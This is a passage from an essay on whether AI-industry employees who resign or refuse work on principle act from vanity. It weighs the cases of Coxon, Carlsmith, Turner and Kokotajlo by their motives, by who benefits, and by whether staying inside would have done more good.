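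Fame is harder to rule out as a motive. A man whose posts reach more than a hundred million people may enjoy the attention, and the public can discuss the motives only of refusers who attract it. Money may also become a less reliable sign of motive. One of the bills before the New York council would give whistleblowers part of any fine that follows from their reports, which would protect people who have evidence of wrongdoing but make it harder to tell who had acted from conviction. Coxon seems to have had little to gain from it, since he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety.

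People who stay are open to the same charge, as Williams's example of the self-absorbed utilitarian would suggest. Carlsmith accepted Anthropic's offer of shares for the time being. A commenter objected that anyone who might have to judge Claude unsafe should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he also cared about being able to donate, his own security and perhaps having children. The last two are also George's wife's reasons. An Anthropic employee added that he hardly noticed his shares affecting what he argued for inside the company, and someone answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The difficulty of judging one's own motives arises here too, with more money involved.

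A quiet refusal leaves the motive unclear. Suppose an engineer deletes a recruiter's email from an AI company because she thinks the work is wrong. She gives up a chance at a salary and nobody else knows, but we still can't tell whether she was protecting her self-image.

### Does anyone else benefit?

The second form of the charge is that only the refuser gains from the refusal. In these cases the answer depends largely on how public the refusal is.

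Turner's resignation did not undo Google's contract. He had more influence as an employee, but that wasn't enough either. The objectors of 2018 did better. They may have protected people whom Google's technology might have helped the military target, but the company abandoned its promise seven years later. Kokotajlo's refusal to be silenced most clearly helped OpenAI's other former employees, who could then speak about the company without risking their shares, whether or not they agreed with him.

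Much of the information Coxon gave the public was already available, because Carlsmith had published similar views when he joined Anthropic, and 1,200 people had signed a milder version in July. Coxon added the example of someone who acted on those views. He noted that people often ask why anyone who believed such things would go on building AI. An employee who stays can answer with Carlsmith's reasons, but these take several thousand words, and listeners may decide that she doesn't mean what she says. The question no longer applied to Coxon. His posts also led Hubinger to admit that Anthropic had no plan, which a reader deciding whether to trust the company would want to know.

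All this counts strongly against the charge, but only because the refusals had effects. Anyone who wants to defend them without appealing to effects has to fall back on Adams's reply that other people care whose ally one is. That reply has some force here, since colleagues who want the race to stop may be encouraged by Coxon, while those who have stayed to make it safer may feel that he has deserted them.

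Confidentiality can take these benefits away. An employee who signs a promise not to criticize the company may still resign on principle, but her former colleagues will hear that she is taking a break, and the public will hear nothing. The six anonymous signers of the 2024 letter could speak, but without the evidence that a name and a risk provide. Other refusals are partly public. According to Antena 3, a Google employee posted a resignation letter internally in May, citing the company's closer ties with the military. The colleagues who read it were best able to understand it and follow the example, but everyone else learned of it secondhand, if at all.

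Carlsmith agreed to let Anthropic approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about other things, including AI, as long as he makes clear he speaks for himself. He also expects informal pressure, and says he will see it as a strong reason to leave if he can't write what he wants. He worries that taking the job will make people trust the company too much, which is partly why he explained himself at such length. While a chemist who joins George's laboratory isn't taken to believe in nerve gas, someone known for worrying about AI does seem to recommend Anthropic by joining it.

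### Could they have done more by staying?

The third form of the charge is that the refuser is neglecting something useful. This is the most serious form for people in AI, because they can often name the useful thing they could be doing. Coxon considered a safety job at Anthropic and didn't take it. Turner already had one at Google and turned down the chance to discuss another at OpenAI. Hill's argument applies to a symbolic protest only when the protester has no opportunity for genuine opposition, and both men apparently had opportunities.

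Whether safety research counts as opposition depends on what the wrong is. If the wrong is building systems that nobody can control, a researcher who finds out how to control them is working against it. If the wrong is that private companies are gambling with people's lives without their consent, she may be helping the gamble go ahead by improving the odds and reassuring the public. Coxon seems to have had the second wrong in mind when he said that even safety work felt complicit. Carlsmith holds that many proposed slowdowns are meant to give safety research more time, so somebody has to do the research, and that it would be unwise to rely entirely on slowdowns that don't need it. He could be right even if safety research is not a form of opposition to the race.

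Turner's case is clearer, because he objected to a particular contract, which safety research would have done nothing to stop. He tried the means that might have stopped it, and they failed. Once Google had signed, he had no obvious way left to oppose the contract effectively from inside, so he probably met Hill's condition on that issue. He didn't meet it on the risk that AI will escape human control, where he could have gone on being useful, but he wasn't protesting about that. A critic can fairly say that by leaving he gave up one good cause for the sake of another.

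It is also hard to know how much an insider can do. Google's staff got their way over Maven but failed over the 2026 contract. In an interview quoted by a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, Holden Karnofsky, who has also worked at Anthropic, was asked when the company should stop development. He said that if its AI were plainly dangerous and showed signs of malice, he personally wouldn't want to be part of it. In less certain cases he would ask what stopping would accomplish, since governments and rivals might take it seriously or might laugh at "those crazy safety doomers" and carry on. So even a whole company's refusal might achieve nothing if nobody understood it. Carlsmith hopes that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do, but he wishes he were more confident of it, and he distrusts plans that rely on the company acting at a crippling loss to itself. If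 he is right, opposition from inside is least dependable in the cases where it matters most.

The refusers' actual conduct is better evidence of their motives than guesses about what they might have done. Two years after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo was running the AI Futures Project and testifying about regulation. Coxon had left Anthropic less than a month before he testified, which is too soon to judge, and testifying at a packed hearing in New York is not tedious work. Before he resigned, Turner drafted 25 pages of contract terms, which few people would do to be admired. This comes close to passing the test of whether a refuser would take a tedious but effective alternative.

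The engineer who deleted the recruiter's email has no such record. If she is a good safety researcher, a critic can point to the job she turned down and ask what she has done instead. If she writes payroll software and knows nothing about alignment, she may not have passed up any useful work at the company, though she could still write to her representative.
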